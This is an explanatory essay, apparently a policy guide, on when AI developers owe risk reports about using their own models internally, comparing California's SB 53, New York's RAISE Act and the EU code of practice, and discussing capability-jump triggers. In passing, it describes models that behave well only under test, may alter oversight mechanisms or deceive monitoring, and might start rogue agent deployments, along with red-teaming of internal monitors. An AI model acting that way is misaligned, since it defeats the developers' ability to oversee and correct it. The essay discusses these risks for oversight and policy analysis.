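# When a New Internal AI Model Needs Its Own Risk Report

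## What an internal use risk report is and why its timing matters

In an internal use risk report, an AI developer describes the risks of using its own models inside the company, the safeguards against those risks, and why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use their newest models for their own software and research work for weeks or months before customers can use them, and some models never reach customers. Laws in California and New York and a European code of practice address this internal use, and Anthropic also publishes risk reports under its own policy.

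A report describes the models a company was running when it wrote the report. Those models change quickly, so somebody has to decide when the report is no longer adequate. A trigger is the condition that makes a new or updated report due. Choosing a trigger is hard, partly because people disagree about what the report should cover.

### What counts as internal use

Internal use is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the company has also released the model. Some papers define internal deployment more narrowly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an early survey of the subject, defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same words. By that definition, a model no longer counts once the company starts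 selling access to it, even if the company's engineers still use it to write training code.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) rejects the definition for roughly this reason. It defines an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or infrastructure: running AI experiments, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining core systems. For most purposes, it does not matter whether the public can also use the model. The paper uses a separate term, "unreleased models", for those that nobody outside the developer can access, because outsiders have particular trouble estimating what a thief could do with such a model.

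*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to writing these reports, takes a middle position. It includes both unreleased models and released ones that run inside the company with enhanced capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters.

The choice affects when a report is due. Suppose a company lets a model it released last year merge code without human review. That change can trigger a report only if privileged tasks count, and not just exclusive models. Counting privileged tasks means someone must assess many more changes, but the broader reading is still the better starting point, because a model could do the same damage to a training pipeline whether or not the public can also buy access to it.

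### What goes into the report

The core of the report is a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Delaney and colleagues ask for an assessment of the available evidence, rather than a proof, that a reader can follow and dispute and that includes the strongest counterarguments. They judge acceptable safety by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other available systems, so an acceptably safe model can still pose some risk. For example, an internal model adds little risk if a public model would help a rogue employee just as much.

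They want the argument made twice, once for models that misbehave on their own initiative and once for employees or contractors who misuse them. Either could sabotage the company's AI research, cause a catastrophe directly (by a large cyberattack, say) or carry off a copy of the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. In each case the developer has three things to argue about:

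- Means: whether the model or insider could do the harm. Evidence includes scores on hard tests of software engineering and AI research, and the share of real tasks in the company's own codebase that the model can complete.
- Motive: whether the model or insider is inclined to do it. For models, one source is the "honeypot" test, in which the model appears to have an unwatched chance to act against its developer. For people, it is background checks and records of security violations.
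- Opportunity: whether the chance would arise. Here the developer reports who and what has access, which commands a model may execute, and how much planted misbehaviour its monitoring catches.

These arguments become outdated at different rates. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to fail first, since a claim that a model can't do something holds only until a more capable model arrives. Arguments from opportunity last as long as the controls work, but controls can have flaws that nobody inside the company has noticed. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Motive will probably matter most in the end, but it is difficult to measure because models sometimes behave well only while they appear to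 be under test.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applies the same three headings to the most capable agents then running inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that those agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures. Any company could have left the exercise without public notice, so the finding depends on the cooperation of the companies it concerns. Still, it is evidence against treating internal use before release as harmless.

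Readers easily confuse a risk report with three other kinds of document that overlap with it. A system card describes a model's test results and safeguards, and the developer usually publishes it when the model is released. Charnock and colleagues note that if developers report on internal use only in system cards, uses with no link to a particular product, such as continuing AI research, may go unreported. An incident report comes after something has gone wrong. Kwon and Casper object that such reports leave out the ordinary operations that came before the failure, so a regulator doesn't know what normal use looks like and can't notice deviations from it. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Its results belong in the risk report, mostly under means, but they don't show whether the model can write to the production codebase or whether anyone is watching when it does.

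A risk report is an argument that outsiders can examine. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version.

### Why models inside the company need separate attention

Keeping an AI model internal reduces some risks because fewer people can abuse it. A stranger cannot ask an unreleased model for help with a weapon, for example. But METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists dangers that begin well before release: someone may steal the model, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue unintended goals while working on the company's own systems. Tests run just before release come too late for all of these dangers.

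Access is the most obvious difference. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, but a model doing AI research inside the company may read proprietary code, change experiments and launch training runs, including runs that produce its successors. In 2025, Stix and colleagues presented much of this as conjecture because there was no public evidence of what permissions internal systems had. They warned that such systems might be able to alter their own weights or the mechanisms meant to oversee them.

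Internal models may also lack the safeguards built into the versions customers use. Developers keep helpful-only models, which have no training or filters to make them refuse harmful requests, so that they can study a model's raw abilities. Stix and colleagues add that safeguards often make a model less capable, and that a company worried about its reputation with customers has less reason to accept this loss of capability in a model customers don't use.

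An internally deployed model also has no outside users to notice faults. After a release, researchers probe the model, users complain and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces no such signals, so outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them.

A company's internal model is usually stronger than its public one, though how long it stays ahead varies a good deal. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and its speech model, Voice Engine, for more than a year. Stix and colleagues also cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared. Delaney and colleagues think the gap has since shortened and give three weeks for GPT-5, but they acknowledge that this figure is how long outside testers had the model. OpenAI's own staff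 may have had it for longer. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

The gap may now be growing again. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than anything the companies had released. They also described a debate about whether to stop releasing new frontier models and reserve them for internal use. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the comparison. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." But if companies do keep their best models to themselves, a system that requires risk reports only at release will never cover those models.

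### The problem of timing

When a company releases a model publicly, it fixes a version and announces it on a particular date, so it can publish a risk report the same day. Internal use seldom has such a date. Engineers try a new model on a few tasks, find it useful, connect it to more tools and eventually come to depend on it. Meanwhile they retrain it on company code or split it into several versions for different jobs, and many of these versions are short-lived. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that its developer assesses in January and then adjusts daily throughout February. By March it may be a substantially different system, though no single adjustment looked important enough to report.

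Whether a new model needs its own report depends largely on the baseline, the earlier model or report it is compared with. Suppose a developer updates a coding agent every week, and each version solves two more tasks in a hundred than the last. Each version is only slightly better than the previous week's, but it solves 26 more tasks in a hundred than the version in a report from thirteen weeks ago. A trigger with the same wording and the same tests could therefore produce several reports with one baseline and none with another.

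If the trigger for a new report is set too low, developers will produce reports that nobody reads. A team that altered its model daily would have to write about ninety reports a quarter if every change counted. Charnock and colleagues worry that frequent reporting would tempt developers to rush the work, and Delaney and colleagues point out that a reporting system is only as useful as the regulator's capacity to assess the reports. If the trigger is set too high, it misses a model that matters, and a system with access to code and weights keeps running on the basis of an argument about a weaker one.

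Missing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than reporting on a harmless one. But if the trigger is set too low, it will produce many unimportant reports, and readers with limited attention might miss the one that matters. A report can also come too late to be useful. Mythos Preview was used internally for six weeks before its announcement, a period that could fall entirely between two quarterly reports.

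There are five main candidates for what should trigger a report. A capability trigger requires one when a model can do substantially more than the baseline, which is known as a capability jump. A compute trigger depends on the amount of computation used in training, which the developer can count before anyone has tested the model. A risk trigger covers any increase in danger, including when a model's abilities stay the same but the developer removes its refusals or gives it new permissions. A calendar trigger requires a report after a fixed interval, regardless of what has changed. A judgement trigger lets responsible people, usually inside the company, decide whether a change is big enough to need a report.

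A trigger tied to an early warning threshold and one tied to the overall level of risk can give different results for the same model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The first trigger might therefore have gone off when the second did not.

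Most proposals combine several rules for when a report is due. Charnock and colleagues say that a fixed schedule is easier to enforce and verify, while a trigger based on changes produces more informative reports but relies on developers to monitor themselves. They suggest a report whenever a developer's internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They largely leave the definition of a significant change to future work.

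## What the law requires and what sets off the duty

California and New York require large developers to send the state a summary of their risk assessments of internal use every three months, and a new internal model, however capable, doesn't make anything due sooner. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to requiring a report for each model, and it lists changes that call for an update. But its reporting duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and it is unclear whether they apply to a model that is only used inside the company.

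### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces an unofficial copy of the statute. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer adds later. This threshold is only a rough measure of danger. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

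Only large frontier developers have to send the state anything about their assessments of internal use. Because revenue determines which developers count as large, the requirement has a gap where internal use matters most. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train a model above the compute threshold and use it only for its own research without having to send California a summary.

The risks in question are catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers risks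 from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it includes internal use.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This is stricter than the marginal-risk test that Delaney and colleagues recommend, because a developer can't discount a risk by showing that a rival's public model provides similar information.

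Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages the risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

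The second of these topics is the closest SB 53 comes to a trigger tied to a new internal model, but it is weak. The statute doesn't define "extensively", and internal use usually grows gradually. One company might count use as extensive once a model has a hundred users, and another when the model is first allowed to change production code. The review is also internal, and the developer doesn't have to send the result to anyone. But the developer must comply with its own framework, and a breach can cost up to $1 million. A trigger written into the framework therefore has legal force, but only to the extent that its wording is precise.

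#### Why a new internal model does not trigger its own report

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an old one, before or when they deploy it. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

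But the statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, likewise describes the duty as arising when a model becomes available to a third party. A company's own engineers aren't a third party. The reference to deploying a model "or" using it extensively internally also supports this reading, since the second half would be redundant if deployment already included internal use. So neither a new internal model nor a large change to one ever triggers a transparency report.

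Giving outside testers access to an unreleased model doesn't count as deployment either, because the definition excludes access whose main purpose is developing or evaluating the model. A private preview for even a few paying customers would count, because the test is whether any third party can use the model.

#### The three-monthly summary

Separately from the transparency report, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its own use of frontier models. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies to the office in writing. The developer doesn't need the office's approval for the schedule. If it chose to report every six months, the state would have to argue that six months was unreasonable to challenge it.

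The statute lists what a transparency report must contain but not what these summaries must contain. It refers to the developer's frontier models in the plural, so one summary can cover all of them. The developer does not have to address a new model separately or name it.

Read literally, the provision requires a summary of "any" assessment, so a developer that makes no assessment of internal use in a particular quarter has nothing to summarise or send. That reading can't excuse a developer from ever assessing internal use, because its framework must describe how it assesses that risk and it must follow that framework. Courts must also interpret the act liberally in favour of its purposes, which include giving the government timely information.

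But no provision fixes how often a developer must assess internal use, or requires a new assessment when a new model arrives. Developers set their own assessment schedules. If a framework called for assessments every January and July, the April and October summaries would have no new assessment to report, and a model that came into use in February could go unassessed until July. A careful company would probably tell the office that it had made no new assessment, though the statute doesn't clearly require this.

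#### Who sees the summaries

Only officials with a specific need to know may read the internal use summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised information about safety incidents. The report doesn't have to cover the summaries, so the public may never learn how many the office received.

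The legislature considered but rejected public reporting on internal models, which an earlier version of the bill required. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 2025 hearing, lists the changes that the bill's backers made to meet objections. They replaced public disclosure of risk assessments of internal models with confidential summaries, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

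Under SB 53, the state could learn of an internal model in one other way, through a critical safety incident report. A developer must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This deception counts even if nobody is hurt, whereas the theft of an unreleased model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Because the duty covers only failures, it doesn't require a developer to report a powerful new model that behaves well.

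### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as RAISE, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the 2025 version and closely follows SB 53, with the same compute threshold, revenue test and definition of "deploy". It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

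The consultancy ML Strategies observes that the California and New York laws both apply to models that companies use only internally. In both states, a new internal model falls under the developer's framework and periodic summary but doesn't trigger a transparency report.

New York gives its regulator more control over the schedule than California does. The default is again a summary every three months. A developer may request another reasonable schedule, but it takes effect only if the regulator agrees. The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

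National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that, under the department's current guidance, summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. The summary for the first quarter of 2027, which ends on 31 March, would be due by 30 April. A company that began using a model on 2 January could therefore wait 118 days before telling the state about it.

That guidance settles when a developer must file, but not what happens if there is no assessment to summarise. New York copied the phrase "any assessment" from California. Some news accounts overstate the duty. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, for example, lists a duty to file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks, but the statute requires only a summary of any assessment that exists.

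DIGIT could close the gap through regulation. The act authorises it to adopt rules and to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could, for instance, require a quarterly assessment, or a notice when a developer starts using a substantially more capable model. California's statute gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power over reporting on internal use.

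Large developers must also register with DIGIT and file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model in New York. They must renew the statement every two years, when ownership of a model changes hands, or when the information in it changes materially. The information the act lists concerns the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so a new model does not by itself require a renewal.

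DIGIT may pass summaries to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share such reports securely between states. The legislature seems to have intended that the public have no right to the summaries. The act exempts from public records requests "a report of assessments" made under its section on transparency, but the duty to send summaries is in its section on reporting. This looks like a drafting error, and because the act also provides for confidential submission, a court would probably read the exemption to cover the summaries. DIGIT's own annual report, which starts in 2028, may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so New York could publish more about internal use than California does.

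New York prepared to enforce the law in late 2026. Infobae reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Her office can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

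Lawmakers may change these duties before they have been applied much. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes RAISE Act 2.0, a bill that would require annual outside audits and quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out. It would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, even one with no sales. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act could instead displace much of the state legislation. BillTrack50's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to committee the same day. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, it would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and the sponsor's summary lists SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law among the laws it would displace.

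### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It has no revenue test. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

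The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to fine providers of these models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

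The main document under the Safety and Security chapter is the Model Report, which the developer submits to the Commission's AI Office. The developer must describe the model and its safeguards and justify its conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable. The report must also cover how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. A Model Report is therefore partly an internal use risk report, and is more detailed than the one either American state requires. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, so it in effect writes some of its own triggers in advance.

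The report is due by the time the developer places the model on the market. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it first supplies an interim one.

#### What requires an update

After that, the developer must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The code gives examples:

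- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or permissions have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
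- New evidence suggests that the original assessment was materially wrong, or that the tests behind it no longer hold up.

This list combines several of the candidate triggers. A jump in capability can require an update, and so can a new permission for an unchanged model or a discovery about one. The wording leaves the developer to decide whether a change is "material" and whether it undermines the justification.

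If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish updating the report before putting the changed version on the market. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" from when it learns of the grounds for an update. It must then give the AI Office access to the report update within five business days of confirming that update.

Even if nothing else triggers an update, the code requires a developer to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. The developer can skip this update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will reach the market within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the developer has identified. The six-month rule covers only models on the market, so a company whose strongest model is internal would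 be updating its report on a weaker one.

#### The "similarly safe or safer" provision

This provision reduces the work for models that add little risk. The developer compares the new model with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published, or have passed the full assessment and had a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

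The new model then has to meet three conditions. First, the developer must foresee no materially different way the model could cause the harm in question. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. Third, the two models must have no known differences, such as in their safeguards or permissions, that could foreseeably raise the risk.

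A model that qualifies for a given risk doesn't need the usual independent external evaluation of that risk, and one that qualifies for every risk is also exempt from the six-month update. The full procedure applies unless the developer shows why the new model doesn't need it. The provision also treats capability and risk separately, so a model with identical scores but fewer safeguards would meet the benchmark condition and fail the comparison of differences.

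### Whether the AI Act reaches purely internal models

The event-based triggers would suit internal use well if they applied to it. The AI Act determines whether they do, since the code can't extend the Act's scope.

The case against applying these duties to internal models rests on the definitions. A provider owes the duties for models that it places on the market, which ordinarily means supplying them to others for distribution or use in the EU. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and another article exempts research and development activity before that point. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the duties should not apply to a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for third parties,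 and that use doesn't affect people's rights.

People who favour a broader reading can cite the same recital, because its exception has conditions. A company might well be unable to provide a chatbot without the internal model that maintains its servers or filters its answers. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers support this argument by listing, as an example of placing a model on the market, its use in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties. The Act also requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development and use as well as its sale, and the two-week notification can be due long before any release.

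A model that does AI research is the hardest case and the most important one here. Its work may lead to next year's product, but this year's product would run without it. The recital doesn't settle whether such a model is essential, and lawmakers probably didn't have this kind of model in mind. Kwon and Casper list unclear scope among the gaps that could leave internal systems without oversight.

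The narrow reading seems stronger for a model that only does research and never reaches a customer, because the research exemptions and the recital both support it. The broad reading is more convincing for a model that keeps a commercial service running. Even then, it is unclear whether the law applies territorially, since a developer might run the model entirely in the United States while selling the service in Europe.

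If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the Model Report is due before that use begins, which is earlier than under any American rule. If it doesn't count, the report isn't due until the company releases the model, and a model it never releases doesn't need one.

The law may cover an internal model if it was developed from one already on the market. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life. If a company sells a model in Europe and then trains a stronger version of it for its own staff, that version is arguably part of the model already on the market. The company might then have to update the existing Model Report, whereas an equally strong internal model trained from scratch would fall outside that report.

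### The three regimes applied to one unreleased model

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope test | Model above 10^26 operations; developer's revenue above $500 million | Same tests, plus a link to New York | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations; placing on the EU market |
| Trigger for a report covering internal use | Calendar | Calendar | Placing on the market; material change; six-month backstop for the most capable marketed models |
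| Deadline | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or another schedule DIGIT accepts; guidance allows 30 days after the quarter ends | By market placement; before a deliberate change reaches the market; otherwise within a reasonable time |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office of the European Commission |
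| Publicity | Confidential | Confidential, with sharing between government bodies | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in revenue and staff in both states trains a new model from scratch with 3 × 10^26 operations. On 11 January 2027, its engineers start using the model to write research code and to maintain the servers behind the company's chatbot, which has customers in Europe. The model is far stronger than anything the company sells. Outside the company, only a group of testers has access. On 20 March, the company replaces the model, which it never released, with a better one.

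California doesn't require a transparency report from the company, because it hasn't deployed the model. Under its framework, the company should have reviewed its safeguards before using the model extensively. If it sends its summaries on the last day of each quarter, the first one that could mention the model goes out on 31 March, 79 days after use began and 11 days after it ended. In New York, the summary is due by 30 April, 41 days after the company stopped using the model. Neither summary will cover the model unless the company assessed the model's internal use in the meantime.

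Those dates would stay the same even if the model were twice as capable, or if the company removed the model's refusals or gave it permission to launch training runs. But if engineers discovered on 1 February that the model had been deceiving the company's monitoring in a way that met the definition of a critical safety incident, the company would have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York.

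In Europe, the company could argue that it has placed nothing on the market and so owes no Model Report. The AI Office could reply that the model was doing maintenance work essential to a service for European customers, so the report was due before 11 January. If the model had done only research, the company would have the stronger argument.

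## Capability jumps: which tests, how large a rise, and compared with which model

Delaney and colleagues want a new report whenever a developer starts using a "substantially more capable or riskier" model internally. Anthropic's policy uses the phrase "significantly more capable", and the European code refers to material changes in capability. To apply any of these phrases, a developer has to choose what to measure, how large a rise counts, and which earlier model to compare the new one with.

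Whether a new model counts as a capability jump can depend on the test, the size of the rise required, and the earlier model used for comparison. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it scored less than 1 point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the company's previous best model, but almost 9 points higher than GPT-5, the flagship from August 2025.

### What to measure

#### Combined indices

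A combined index turns a model's scores on many tests into a single number. Delaney and colleagues suggest reporting the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, or a similar index that a developer can run in-house.

As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index uses a technique from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark, or standard test, has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch estimates all of these together from a large table of results, using this formula:

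expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

Under the formula, a single test makes a poor trigger because the same improvement in a model can raise its score a lot or hardly at all. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty of about 145. If a model goes from 2 points below that difficulty to 2 points above it, its expected score rises from about 40 to 60 percent. If it starts 20 points above, the same 4-point improvement adds less than 1 percentage point. An index depends less on any one test because it combines tests of many difficulties.

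At an internal launch, an index would detect a broad improvement even if the gain in each skill were small. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, says the method can also detect sudden accelerations in progress, which some researchers expect if AI systems start to automate AI research.

An index is worse at catching narrow improvements. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. It therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and gives the example of a model that performs like a 160 in mathematics but only a 155 overall. A single number can also combine gains with losses. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi thought OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

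Epoch can't score an internal model unless the developer provides results. It also requires at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent, which is harder to meet as models approach full marks. A developer can run its own version instead. The reference page *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic has adapted Epoch's software and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, which matters little if Anthropic only compares its own models with each other. However, outsiders can't reproduce the result.

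#### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A rise from two hours to eight is easier to interpret than a rise of 10 points on an arbitrary scale. The time horizon and Epoch AI's index tend to move together. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Epoch uses both to study whether progress has accelerated.

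A time-horizon trigger would catch an improvement in sustained work, which matters for an agent that runs unsupervised on a company's codebase. But it could miss a model that had become much better at a short but dangerous task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. It also stops working once models can complete nearly all the tasks in the test. If few of those tasks would take a person longer than a day, such a model's estimated time horizon is largely a guess.

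#### Tests of AI research and software engineering

RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering tasks in machine learning. SWE-Bench Pro tests whether agents can complete long software engineering tasks. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report internal models' scores on both, so that outsiders can spot capability jumps in areas where autonomous AI could be dangerous. Delaney and colleagues also favour these tests, because companies mostly use internal models as agents in research and development rather than to answer single questions.

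These tests would detect a model that could speed up AI research, even if its general knowledge had barely improved. They would miss better knowledge of biology that a rogue employee could exploit. They are also difficult to run reliably, need a lot of computing power, and may be close to saturation, the point at which the best models score so near the maximum that the tests can't separate them.

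To limit the burden, Charnock and colleagues would apply their 90-day rule to these scores too, with earlier reporting after a major internal update. That schedule makes sense for disclosure, but it is circular as a trigger for a new risk report. If the scores are meant to show whether an update is major, the developer can't wait for a major update before running the tests. It needs a less demanding set of tests to run on every model before putting it to work.

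#### Dangerous-capability tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three ways of testing whether a model could contribute to a serious attack in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Developers can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model. They can test whether it overcomes a specific bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills. Or they can simulate much of an attack, for example by asking novices to attempt a sequence of steps with and without the model. Simulations give the most direct evidence about harm, but they need human participants and take much longer. For internal models that change every few weeks, benchmark comparisons are the only practical trigger for a new report, and the slower tests can supply evidence for it.

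Tests of a specific dangerous capability can catch an improvement that a general index would dilute. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. It scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, compared with Sol's 30.3 percent.

Whether those rises would trigger a report depends on whether the rule measures them in percentage points or relative to Sol's score. Astra scored 21.5 percentage points higher than Sol on ExploitBench and 12.1 points higher on ExploitGym, so a 15-point rule would count only the ExploitBench result. In relative terms, Astra's score was 27 percent higher on ExploitBench and 40 percent higher on ExploitGym, so a rule that required a score at least one-third higher would count only the ExploitGym result.

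Dangerous-capability tests miss abilities that nobody thought to test for. The Forum notes that a model with a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate assessment even if it scores lower than earlier models on traditional benchmarks.

#### Work inside the company

A developer can also measure how many real software tasks a model completes in the company's own codebase. This would identify a model that works unusually well with the company's tools, something no public benchmark can test. Delaney and colleagues concede that the measure is hard to define. A developer has to decide how to count and weight tasks of different sizes, and how much human help a model can have before the work no longer counts as its own.

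The completion rate has two further problems as a trigger. Staff tend to give harder tasks to better models, so the rate may stay at 60 percent while the work becomes far more demanding. The company also can't calculate the rate until people are using the model, by which time the report is late. It could avoid both problems by running every new model on a fixed set of past tasks before launch. Even then, success at ordinary engineering would be weak evidence of an ability to help make weapons.

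Staff surveys can also indicate a capability jump. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that employees using Mythos Preview had a fourfold average increase in productivity. Delaney and colleagues warn that such results depend on how the company words the question and whom it asks, so a survey is better as a check on the other measures than as a trigger for a new risk report.

#### Signals during training

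Developers can get some information about a model before it is ready for ordinary tests by measuring its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The Frontier Model Forum describes perplexity as a more continuous measure of progress than benchmarks and says it is available throughout training. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its successive base models in November 2026, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development.

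A company could use perplexity, like effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), as a sign that a report will soon be due. But because perplexity is measured on the base model, it would miss any improvement from later training, better tools or more time to think, which provide much of an internal agent's usefulness.

### Why scores mislead

A model's score depends on the test, the software around the model and the testers' effort. Some of these can hide a real jump, and others can produce a false one.

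A saturated benchmark cannot show a jump in capability. Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so no successor can do better, and a rule that relied on ExploitBench could never require another report. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a law or company policy that named one particular test would need regular revision.

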